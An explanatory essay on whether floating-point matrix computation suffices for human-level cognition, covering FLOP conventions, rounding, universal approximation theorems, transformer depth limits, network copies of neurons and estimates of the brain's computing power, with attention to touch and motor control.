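# Is Floating-Point Matrix Computation Enough for Human-Level Cognition? The Evidence, and the Gaps in Touch and Motor Control

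## What the claim says and how a case can test it

Most of the computing in a modern AI system is matrix multiplication, in which the computer takes a table of stored numbers, called a matrix, multiplies them in pairs with incoming numbers, and adds up the products. Systems that consist mostly of this arithmetic recognise objects in photographs, play the board game Go, write software and prove theorems, and some people conclude that it is enough for everything a human brain does. This conclusion is hardest to check for touch and skilled movement, because there the arithmetic depends on sensors and motors that may be much worse than skin and muscle.

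### The arithmetic

Suppose three numbers come in (2, 4 and 1) and two should go out. An artificial neural network, or network for short, holds one number, a weight, for every pairing of an input with an output:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Output B | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

Output A is (0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 4) + (2 × 1) = −1.

Output B is (1 × 2) + (0.25 × 4) + (−0.5 × 1) = 2.5.

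Each weight sets how much an input counts for or against an output. Real networks do the same with tables of weights that have thousands of rows and columns.

The example takes six multiplications and four additions, which makes ten floating-point operations (FLOPs), but engineers would usually count twelve. Chips carry out a multiplication and the addition to a running total as one fused step, and the standard convention, which *Activation-Keyed Momentum* (2026) follows, counts every fused step as two FLOPs. Multiplying an a × b table by a b × c table then takes 2abc FLOPs, here 2 × 2 × 3 × 1 = 12. *Simpler Diffusion (SiD2)* (2024), a paper on image generation, counts a multiply-add as one FLOP, which would give six. Anyone who compares published FLOP counts, or speeds in FLOPs per second (FLOP/s), has to allow for this factor of two.

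A floating-point number has a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent, like 6.02 × 10²³, so it can be huge or tiny, but the computer has to round it to its leading digits. In the common 16-bit format, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, because the next number the format can hold is 2,050. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of addition. Computing 2,048 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s first gives 2,050. Trained networks mostly work despite errors of this size, though theorems about what networks can represent often assume unlimited precision, which no chip has.

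A network stacks these multiplications in layers, with a simple nonlinear function between them. A popular choice replaces every negative number with zero, which would turn the outputs above from (−1, 2.5) into (0, 2.5) before they go on to the next table. Without this function, stacking layers would add nothing, because multiplying by one table and then another gives the same result as multiplying by a single table worked out beforehand. So "it's all matrix multiplication" is not quite true. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) reports that in one layer of BERT, a language model, matrix multiplications made up 99.80% of the FLOPs in training but only 61% of the running time. The rest of the time went to steps that do very little arithmetic but fetch a lot of numbers from memory.

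Training finds the weights through repeated small corrections. Suppose output A should have been 0 instead of −1. Calculus gives the direction in which each of its three weights should move to reduce the squared error, and a small step that way changes them from 0.5, −1 and 2 to 0.54, −0.92 and 2.02. The same inputs now produce −0.58, which is closer to 0. Training repeats this over a great many examples, adjusting all the weights at once. Computing the corrections (the gradients) takes about twice as much matrix multiplication as producing the output, so one training step takes roughly three times as much computation as one use of the network.

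### A silicon person

George Hotz, a programmer who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai and blogs as geohot, put the claim in a very strong form in August 2020, in a post with the title "A Silicon Person". Hotz splits a person into inputs, computation and outputs. The inputs are two 126-megapixel cameras, one per retina, and a stereo microphone, plus "other sensors we don't care about". The outputs are a keyboard and a mouse, plus other outputs that get the same dismissal. In between sits the brain, where a synapse (the junction at which one nerve cell signals to another) multiplies and a neuron adds up. Each synapse is then one weight and one multiply-add. With 100 trillion synapses and a top firing rate of 200 times a second, Hotz arrives at 20 petaFLOP/s, or 20 million billion operations a second, and 200 terabytes of 16-bit weights. (That counts a multiply-add as one FLOP;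 the standard convention would double it.)

The claim depends on equating a synapse with a multiply-add. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) makes the same comparison more carefully, saying that a synapse firing is similar in computational complexity to a multiply-add, but that the match is not exact because firings are discrete events. Neuroscientists would have to determine how much this difference matters.

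Hotz's list leaves out the skin, the muscles, and the sense of where one's limbs are as inputs, and the hands as outputs. A keyboard records which keys were pressed, but not how the fingers found and pressed them by feel. Turing (1950) is a respectable precedent for leaving out the body. It replaced "Can machines think?" with a test by written questions and answers, and one advantage was the "fairly sharp line" this drew between physical and intellectual capacities. Turing also saw little point in dressing up a thinking machine in artificial flesh. But excluding the body fits Turing's question about thinking better than it fits Hotz's claim, which, according to its title, is about a person.

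In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that we have no idea what goes on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices and tensors of floating-point numbers" (a tensor is a table that may have more than two dimensions). Critics of that complaint have argued that any capable system may have to look like this. They point out that animals became clever by growing large numbers of similar neurons, and that programmers spent decades writing rules for vision, speech and translation by hand before trained networks outperformed those rules. They also argue that a system that can handle everything people write about must hold an enormous amount of information about the world, so it would be hard to read in any format. Defenders of the complaint answer that evolution could only build what living tissue can grow in small steps. They add that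 a computer is already a mass of simple identical units, its transistors, and that the software running on it doesn't have to be one too.

That dispute is about whether large tables of weights are *necessary*. Suppose they are. It would not follow that they are enough.

### Three readings of "enough"

Matrix arithmetic is *sufficient in principle* for peeling an orange if some matrix computation exists that, given the same signals from the eyes and skin, would send the same signals to the muscles as a person's brain does. Nobody has to know the weights or how to find them. Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy on the brain's computing power uses the same standard. It estimates how many operations would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, leaving aside what it would take to train such a system.

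It is *sufficient in practice* if training can find that computation, and a machine can run it, with data, time and power that people can get. Hotz's own figures show how far this can be from the first reading. On the podcast Latent Space, Hotz later defined a "person of compute" as 20 petaFLOP/s, or about 64 of Nvidia's A100 chips. But in the 2020 post, the same type of chip does only about 1 teraFLOP/s of useful work because it can't fetch weights from memory any faster. At that rate, 20 petaFLOP/s takes 20,000 chips, and Hotz's total with learning included is 40,000 chips drawing 16 megawatts. The post also gives no method for finding the 100 trillion weights and no data to find them with.

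The computation is *sufficient for a whole person* if it can peel the orange when connected to existing sensors and motors. A robot that peeled oranges as well as people do would confirm the claim under all three readings, but only for that task. Hotz's argument, if every step holds, supports only the first reading, and only for a person without hands or skin.

"As well as people do" also needs defining, since people differ in ability. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses the example of chess, which humans in general play badly and Magnus Carlsen plays far better than most. A chess program can therefore be superhuman or mediocre depending on which human it is compared with. The choice matters much less for walking, which healthy adults all do about equally well.

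Speed and reliability are separate measures. Erdil notes that many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer questions about them with reasonable accuracy, which no person can do at any level of skill. Reliability may matter most for physical work. A robot that gets each step of a chore right 95% of the time will finish a chore of twenty independent steps about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time, and most people would still not trust it with fragile things.

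### Moravec's paradox

AI's successes and failures fit a well-known pattern called Moravec's paradox, in which tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to get a computer to play checkers or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but "difficult or impossible" to get one to match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving about.

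Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve how animals see and move, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. We are still bad at abstract thought, he argued, so it feels harder than seeing, which all of us do superbly. In a 1998 exchange on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he accused the founders of AI of capturing only the conscious surface of thought, when most human intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second. In Edge's *Ripples and Puddles*, he also points out that eyes and ears deliver megabytes of data every second, enough to overwhelm the computers of the time before any reasoning began.

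A skill's age doesn't fully explain how hard it is for machines. Communication is an old skill, as Erdil observes, yet computers exchange information far faster than we do. Erdil adds a second condition, that getting better at the skill must have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Skills that meet both conditions should vary little from person to person, because selection has already pushed everyone close to the same level. So, as a rule of thumb, the bigger the gap between the best people and the median person after equal training, the sooner machines should catch up.

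The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of all tasks and plot how hard each one is for people against how hard it is for machines. The usual examples are easy for one and hard for the other. Plenty of tasks are easy for both (judging how bright an image is, playing noughts and crosses) or hard for both (picking hit songs, reading undeciphered scripts), but AI researchers rarely bring these up because they don't find them interesting. If those tasks are left out, the plot will slope downwards whether or not the paradox is true.

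*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Jacob Schaal, 2025) covered a broad set of tasks, some 19,000 from a US government database of occupations. Its ranking was what Moravec would expect, with management and science most open to automation and maintenance, farming and construction least. But the index applied Moravec's paradox without testing it, since no machine attempted any of the tasks. Language models scored the written descriptions on factors taken from Erdil's theory, and their instructions gave plumbing repair as an example of work where the human brain keeps a large advantage. The two most similar raters agreed well (a correlation of 0.81), which shows that they read the instructions alike.

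Narayanan's objection holds for the famous examples: they cannot support a law about tasks in general.

### What a success proves and a failure does not

The pattern does not show that weighted sums, which work for Go, cannot work for handling oranges.

If a network does a task as well as people do, by a stated measure, then matrix arithmetic is sufficient for that task, regardless of any theory about what brains have and chips lack. It is worth checking whether the network itself did the hard part, rather than a conventional program or a person, and whether its ability transfers to objects or places that were not in the training data.

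It is less clear how much success at one task is evidence of success at another, and this depends partly on how uniform the brain is. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen describes an experiment in which Mriganka Sur's team rerouted the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed a rough version of the map found in the visual cortex, and the ferrets could learn to respond to lights through it. If one learning scheme serves several senses, success in vision is some evidence about touch. Nielsen notes that the tests measured only crude vision. He also gives the contrary view of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who held that the brain is hundreds of differently built parts and that intelligence has no single trick behind it.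 If Minsky is right, success at one task is little evidence about others.

Failures are much harder to interpret. A robot may crush a paper cup because its fingertips have no sensors, its motors are too slow to let go in time, or its training included no paper cups. None of these is a fault in the arithmetic. Narayanan recalls that computer vision was a stock example of Moravec's paradox until around 2012, when neural networks suddenly got much better at recognising objects. The scientific ideas had largely been in place since the 1980s, but the field had not been using graphics processors, chips that do this arithmetic quickly. It would have been wrong to conclude from the failures in 2005 that computer vision could not be built from weighted sums.

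Every success supports the claim that matrix computation is "sufficient in principle", and no failure can refute it, which is too convenient. Failures can count against the other two versions of the claim. "Sufficient in practice" can be false at a given date if people with plenty of data and computing power keep trying and failing. "Sufficient for a whole person" is false for any task that the available robots cannot do, whatever the reason.

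A robot's failure is also easier to diagnose when a person tries the same task by teleoperation, controlling the robot from a distance through its own cameras and grippers. If the operator can hold the paper cup without crushing it, the hardware was good enough and the problem is in the computation or its training. If the operator crushes it too, the sensors or motors may be at fault. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the operator has decades of practice using their hands, which no training set contains.

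## What networks of rounded numbers can compute in principle

Around 1989, mathematicians proved that matrix arithmetic is enough in principle for practically any task that turns a fixed-length list of numbers into another list of numbers. The proofs assumed exact arithmetic and networks of unlimited size. Newer work accounts for rounding but still assumes unlimited size.

### From "exclusive or" to any continuous function

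"Exclusive or" is about the smallest task that needs more than one layer. The output is 1 if exactly one of the inputs x and y is 1, and 0 if neither or both are. A single weighted sum, ax + by + c, can't compute this. Its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to a + b + 2c, and so do its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but for exclusive or, those totals must be 0 and 2.

Two hidden units (intermediate numbers between input and output) solve the problem. Let h₁ = max(0, x + y) and h₂ = max(0, x + y − 1), and let the output be h₁ − 2h₂:

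| x | y | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Here h₁ counts the ones, and h₂ rises above zero only when there are two of them, in which case it cancels the count.

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that one layer of hidden units is enough for every continuous function. The network computes a sum

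a₁·s(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂·s(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₙ·s(wₙ·x + bₙ)

where x is the list of inputs, w₁·x is their weighted sum for the first hidden unit, and s is a continuous function that levels off at 0 on the left and at 1 on the right. Take any continuous function of inputs between 0 and 1, and any tolerance, however small. Some choice of n and of the weights then keeps the network within that tolerance at every input. This is the universal approximation theorem, and it puts no limit on n or on the size of the weights.

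The function max(0, t) keeps growing, but max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1) levels off, so two units like those in the example can replace one of Cybenko's. It's easy to see why the theorem is true for a single input. Large weights make each unit's rise so steep that it is nearly a step, and enough steps of the right heights make a staircase that closely follows any continuous curve. Cybenko's proof for many inputs is less helpful because it doesn't show how to construct the sum. It assumes that there is a continuous function that no such sum can approximate closely, and derives a contradiction.

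Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, showed that any continuous, bounded s that isn't constant will work on any closed and bounded set of inputs. Polynomials don't work. For example, if the hidden units square their inputs, the network's output is always a quadratic, however many units it has. Hornik also proved that with a smooth enough s, the network can match a function's rates of change as well as its values. This is useful in robotics, where an arm should pass through the right points at the right speed.

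Decisions such as "hold" or "let go" jump from one value to another, which a continuous function can't do. Cybenko's theorem for such decisions is therefore slightly weaker. The network will get some inputs wrong, but their share of all possible inputs can be made as small as one likes.

### What rounding changes

None of this automatically holds on a chip, where 2,048 + 1 can round to 2,048. *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of (1/δ) × (1 + δ − 1), which in exact arithmetic equals 1 for every δ except zero. In the 16-bit format with δ = 1/4,096, the sum 1 + δ rounds to 1, so the bracket and the whole expression become 0.

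The networks in the older proofs can break in the same way. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, point to this component of one of them:

½ × [max(0, x + y) − max(0, −x − y) − max(0, x − y) − max(0, y − x)]

With exact arithmetic, the result is the smaller of x and y. But if x is 8,192 and y is 1, the 16-bit format rounds both x + y and x − y to 8,192, and the result is 0 instead of 1. Other proofs use weights above 65,504, the largest number the format can represent.

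Networks can get around these problems. Park and colleagues proved in 2024 that networks of rounded numbers can still memorise any finite list of inputs and outputs, and approximate any continuous function. The number of weights grows at the same rate as it would with exact arithmetic. Hwang and colleagues then proved that for any function of inputs between −1 and 1, continuous or not, some floating-point network gives the correctly rounded answer at every input. Cybenko's theorem guarantees only a close approximation, but the floating-point result can be stronger because a computer has finitely many inputs to get right. The 16-bit format, for example, has 30,721 different numbers from −1 to 1.

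Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, made the result more realistic. Graphics processors don't always add from left to right, and they often compute functions like the sigmoid with a small error in the last digit. Four layers are still enough for nearly all the activation functions in common use. Cosine is an exception because networks built on it can't represent functions that take different values at zero and at the smallest positive number in the format.

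Rounding can even help, because stacked layers need something nonlinear between them and rounding is nonlinear. In the 16-bit format, (x + 2,048) − 2,048 is a step function made only from additions. It equals 0 for every x from 0 to 1, and 2 for every x between 1 and 3. Hwang and colleagues show that a program with only floating-point additions and multiplications, and no loops or branches, can reproduce any floating-point program that takes finite numbers as input and eventually stops. So for a fixed number of inputs, adding and multiplying rounded numbers is enough to compute anything a digital computer can.

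### One pass through a fixed number of layers

These theorems fix the number of inputs and let the network grow. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, instead has a fixed number of layers and must process texts of very different lengths.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that everything a transformer computes in one pass lies in a class of problems called TC⁰, provided that the number of bits in its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. That condition is realistic, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, if the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A threshold gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value, and 0 otherwise. *Transformers in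 Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone would use. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the parallelism that makes transformers practical to train at huge scale, where each layer handles all the words at once, and they expect any network with this advantage to have similar limits.

TC⁰ includes addition, multiplication, division and sorting. It probably doesn't include the following game. Five cups stand on a table, with a ball under one of them, and somebody hands over a long list of swaps: cup 2 with cup 5, cup 1 with cup 3, and so on. Where does the ball end up? Going through the list one swap at a time makes this easy, but a circuit with a fixed number of layers can't take one step per swap. The problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as most complexity theorists believe, no transformer can solve it in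 one pass for lists of every length. (For any one length some network can, by the universal approximation theorems, but longer lists would need ever larger or deeper networks.)

The limit on the cup game still rests on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. AI systems settled several famous questions about complexity in 2026, but neither of the two results below decides this one. The first, L = RL = BPL, means that random choices add no power to computation with very little memory. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI followed it with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The second, VP ≠ VNP, concerns exact additions and multiplications, and implies that some easily defined quantities take an impractical number of them to compute. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, credits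 this result to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Some limits don't depend on unproven assumptions. Every problem in the version of TC⁰ that Merrill and Sabharwal use can be solved with very little memory, and mathematicians have known since the 1960s that some problems need more. One example is working out who can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on boards of any size. No transformer can do this in one pass, but people can't do it either.

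A transformer can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps. It produces text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next pass. If it writes down where the ball is after every swap, each pass only has to look up one swap and move the ball once. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 pieces of text has gone through 100,000 layers in sequence. With suitable weights, a transformer can also carry out a long computer program by repeatedly writing out the program's state, since each step of the program is a simple operation. This takes time because the passes can't run in parallel.

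A robot gets something similar without writing, because each movement changes what its sensors detect next. It may have time for only one pass through its network before it has to act, but brains have little time too. At the top firing rate of 200 per second that Hotz assumed, only about 100 firings can follow one another in half a second. So the depth limit is a poor reason to think that networks can't catch a slipping glass. It matters more for long chains of reasoning, which people also tend to do with pencil and paper.

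### Objections in principle

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no machine can match a human mathematician. Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules that covers ordinary arithmetic, one can construct a statement G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". The system can't prove G, so G is true. According to Lucas and Penrose, a mathematician can see that G is true, but a machine that follows the system's rules can't prove it. They held that the same argument applies to any machine proposed as a model of the mathematician.

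The argument's weak point is its assumption that the mathematician knows the system is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. It's hard to see how anyone could know that a system complicated enough to reproduce everything a mathematician would ever assert is consistent, and it may well not be, since mathematicians contradict themselves. Turing had already answered a version of the objection in 1950, remarking that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits. A network that outputs mathematics also isn't confined to the theorems of one consistent system, because it can guess and be wrong, as people can.

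Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, objects to computability theory itself, which she calls "deliberately narrower than cognition". One of her reasons is that mathematicians prove theorems that lie outside the logic of artificial computers. Goodstein's theorem is a natural example of a theorem that can't be proved from the usual axioms of arithmetic. It says that certain sequences of whole numbers always come back down to zero, even after growing enormously. But mathematicians prove it by using stronger axioms, and a computer can use those too. Her other reason is that neurons do more than transistors. That is true, but it's an argument for using many transistors per neuron. It would count against computation in principle only if neurons did something that no number of transistors could imitate.

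Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that neural networks can't become generally intelligent at any scale, because they are static function approximators that can't restructure themselves. People change with experience, so they may respond differently to the same touch tomorrow. But a fixed function can handle this if its inputs include a memory and its outputs include an updated memory for the next step. The memory can even contain the weights of another network, which then change as the system learns. Bui also argues that the universal approximation theorem is at the wrong level of abstraction. This objection is partly right, because a theorem that covers every function equally can't explain why networks are good at some tasks and bad at others. Whether a network "genuinely understands" is a separate question from whether it can give the same outputs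 as a person.

A more physical objection is that brains use continuous quantities, such as voltages and chemical concentrations, while a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values. Exact real numbers would be more powerful, because a single weight with infinitely many digits could store the answers to infinitely many questions, including some that no computer program can answer.

Noise hides all but the first few digits of a cell's voltage. Suppose the voltage varies over a range of 100 millivolts and jitters at random by about 1 millivolt. Other cells can then distinguish roughly 100 levels, which fit into 7 bits. Averaging readings increases precision, but each further bit takes four times as many readings, so reaching the 53 significant bits of a 64-bit floating-point number would take more than 10²⁷ readings.

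The brain may amplify tiny differences, so a digital copy would probably soon behave differently from the original. A defender of continuity could count this against the copy, but the original brain would also behave differently if it could receive the same signals twice, because the noise would not repeat. It's therefore unreasonable to demand identical outputs. The copy has to match the range of things the person might have done, and a computer can supply the variation with random numbers.

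### Size, training and inputs

Cybenko wrote in 1989 that the overwhelming majority of approximation problems would probably require "astronomical numbers of terms". For rounded numbers, a counting argument shows this. Ten 16-bit inputs between −1 and 1 have about 7 × 10⁴⁴ possible combinations, and an arbitrary function may assign any output to each of them. A network with fewer 16-bit weights than there are combinations has fewer possible settings than there are functions, so it can't represent most of those functions. A single fingertip sensor could supply more than ten inputs.

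Better algorithms won't make the worst cases practical. Aaronson reports that OpenAI has proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. With the best possible method, doubling the sides of two very large square matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method. That saves a lot of work, but the worst cases would still need 10⁴⁴ weights.

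Smaller networks are possible because useful functions are far from arbitrary. For example, a cup that weighs 1% more needs nearly the same grip. The theorems don't assume such regularities, so we can't use them to determine how small a network for gripping cups could be.

These theorems don't provide a way to find the weights either, and training can fall far short of what they show is possible. Hwang and colleagues proved that if any classifier is robust, meaning that tiny changes to a picture never change its answer, then some floating-point network gives the same answers and a simple method can prove that it is robust. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the best provably robust networks they cite were right less than 63% of the time, while ordinary networks exceeded 99%. Rounding may also mislead training. According to *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic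 Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (2026), a network can combine arbitrary outputs with arbitrary computed gradients, so in principle it could give the right answers while its gradients are useless for training. Training usually works despite rounding, but no theorem about what networks can represent guarantees that it will.

Finally, the theorems start from numbers that are already inside the computer. Park and colleagues observe in their 2026 proof that if the first layer gives the same result for two different inputs, no later layer can separate them. The same applies to sensors. If a gripper's sensors give identical readings for a dry glass and a wet one, the network will command the same grip force for both, however many weights it has.

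## One neuron and one brain written as arithmetic

The theorems imply that some network can imitate a neuron and that a larger one can imitate a brain, but they don't give a realistic size for either. Researchers have found workable sizes for a single neuron by experiment, but they have only estimates for a whole brain, which range over many powers of ten.

### From weighted sums to spikes

A neuron receives signals on branches called dendrites and sends signals down a long fibre called an axon, which meets other cells at synapses. When a signal reaches a synapse, it releases a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell. Ions flow through these channels and raise or lower the voltage across the cell's outer membrane. The size of the change a synapse produces is its weight. If the voltage at the cell body reaches a threshold, the cell fires, and a pulse of about a millisecond, called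 a spike, travels down the axon to the next synapses.

The simplest models of how a neuron fires are close to the weighted sum of an artificial unit, except that timing matters. Suppose a cell fires when its voltage is 15 millivolts above the resting level, and any rise fades to 37% of its size after 20 milliseconds. Two inputs of 8 millivolts that arrive together add up to 16, and the cell fires. If the second arrives 20 milliseconds late, only about 3 millivolts of the first are left, so the total is about 11 and the cell does not fire. In an artificial unit, inputs don't fade, and the unit adds all the numbers it receives in one pass.

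The outputs also differ, since a unit can output a number such as 0.3 or 7, while a neuron either spikes or doesn't. A synapse therefore has nothing to multiply and just adds its weight to the voltage when a spike arrives. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) counts this as a single addition in the simplest case.

Real dendrites do more than add up their inputs. Many synapses in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, have NMDA receptors. These channels let more current through when the voltage of the surrounding membrane is already raised, so such a synapse has a bigger effect if its neighbours on the same branch have just been active.

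### Copying a neuron

*Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) reprints a 2021 experiment by Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London that measured how much this matters. They started with a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron, from the part of a rat's brain that handles touch. The simulation solves thousands of equations for the voltages and currents along the cell's dendrites. They fed it random spikes at synapses all over the dendrites, collected more than 200 hours of simulated activity, and trained neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, whether the cell would fire.

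A network with seven layers, each 128 units wide, used the last 153 milliseconds of input to predict when the cell would fire, with an AUC of 0.9911. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher rating to a random millisecond in which the cell fired than to one in which it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Its error in predicting the voltage at the cell body was typically about 0.7 millivolts. It also worked on clustered and synchronised inputs unlike its training data. Of all the networks the researchers tried, only those with five to eight layers passed their AUC threshold of 0.991.

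An AUC of 0.99 sounds better than it is, because spikes are rare. If a cell fires once a second, wrongly predicting a spike in only 0.2% of the other milliseconds would produce two false spikes for every real one, though some of these may be real spikes predicted slightly early or late.

The network needed most of its depth to model the NMDA receptors. When the cell had none, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units could copy it. For a simple cell that only adds, leaks and fires, one hidden unit was enough.

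But the number of layers also depends on the type of network. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same simulated cell with 8,104 weights instead of about 10 million. Their model adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite, passes the totals through a small network with one hidden layer, and uses the result to update a set of stored numbers that fade with time. The earlier network stored nothing between steps, so it recomputed each output from the last 153 milliseconds of input. A standard recurrent network, which also carries numbers forward from step to step, needed only 266,000 weights.

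The compact model needs information about which synapses are neighbours, and it performs worse if that information is wrong. It also performs worse without its hidden layer, so the cell isn't just a weighted sum with a memory. But it is misleading to say that a neuron "is" a seven-layer network, because Beniaguev, Segev and London called their network's size an upper bound.

Both teams copied a simulation of a neuron, and nobody knows exactly how well that simulation matches the living cell. Carlsmith explains that neuroscientists can't run the same test on a real neuron because they can't record or stimulate all of its synapses at once.

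### Human neurons and useful work

Human neurons are harder to copy than rat neurons. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, review models based on tissue removed during epilepsy or tumour surgery. In one model of a human cell, about 25 places on the dendrites could produce NMDA-driven spikes independently, compared with 14 in a rat cell. Some human dendrites also respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together, a function called "exclusive or" that a single weighted sum can't compute. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that dendrites in the upper layers of the cortex total an average of 11.6 millimetres per cell in humans and 5.5 in rodents.

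Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, trained the same kind of three-layer network to copy 12 human and 12 rat cells, again in simulation. The worse the copy, the more complex they rated the cell, using the index

½ × log₁₀(1,000 × (1 − AUC))

which is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9. The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22. In the list of scores in Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, every human cell is above every rat cell. The total surface area of the dendrites was the best single predictor, and the stronger NMDA effects in human synapses also contributed. Converted back, the averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the copies of human cells had about twice the error but were still good.

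The press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (Steigman, 2026), went further and said that human neurons perform "significantly more complex computations than those of other mammals", but the only other mammal in the study was the rat. Also, a cell that is hard to copy isn't necessarily good at anything. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does.

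*What can a neuron compute* (2026) does test whether a neuron can do useful work. It uses a network copy of a rat neuron to work out how strong the synapses should be and where on the dendrites they should sit. With these settings, one simulated neuron classified images and sounds much better than a weighted sum could, and determined whether the number of ones among ten inputs was odd. This is surprising. When Carlsmith was writing, the AI researcher Paul Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could classify handwritten digits.

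A living neuron would have to find such settings without a network copy to guide it. *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell* (Moldwin and Segev, 2020) describes a much simpler rule that adjusts the synapses after each mistake. With this rule, the simulated cell did about as well as an ordinary weighted sum.

### Operations per second for a whole brain

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do the brain's tasks:

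- The mechanistic method counts events in the brain's cells and the operations needed to imitate them.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scales up.
- The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. On 20 watts, the brain can erase at most about 10²² bits per second.
- The communication method compares the traffic of signals inside the brain with the traffic inside computers. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

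None of these estimates establishes the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the task to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need fewer.

The mechanistic method gets the most weight, and it is mostly one multiplication:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
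| FLOPs per spike | 1 | 100 |
| **Total FLOP/s** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

The range for FLOPs per spike spans a factor of 100, and the other two rows span a factor of 10 each. The low value for FLOPs per spike is the single addition described above. The high value allows for details such as the gradual opening and closing of channels after a spike, which one researcher estimates at 40 FLOPs.

Hotz also counted one operation per spike, but got 20 petaFLOP/s by using the top firing rate of 200 spikes per second. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie, whom Carlsmith cites, estimates that even an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. At one spike per second, Hotz's calculation gives 0.1 petaFLOP/s.

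The table doesn't include the computation that determines when each neuron fires. That computation is small if a neuron is a simple sum with a threshold. But Carlsmith estimates that the seven-layer network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so running one for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. With the compact model of the same cell, the total would be about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, assuming that each of its 8,104 weights is used in one multiply-add per millisecond. That is about a thousand times lower, but still more than ten times the top of Carlsmith's range.

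Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These are personal judgements, and the field has no consensus.

Moravec had already used the functional method in 1988 and arrived at 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Moravec started with the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye that does the first processing of an image. In Moravec's account, it detects edges and motion at about a million places, ten times a second. Computer-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, or 10⁹ instructions per second in total. Moravec then multiplied by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's size to that of the retina's processing tissue.

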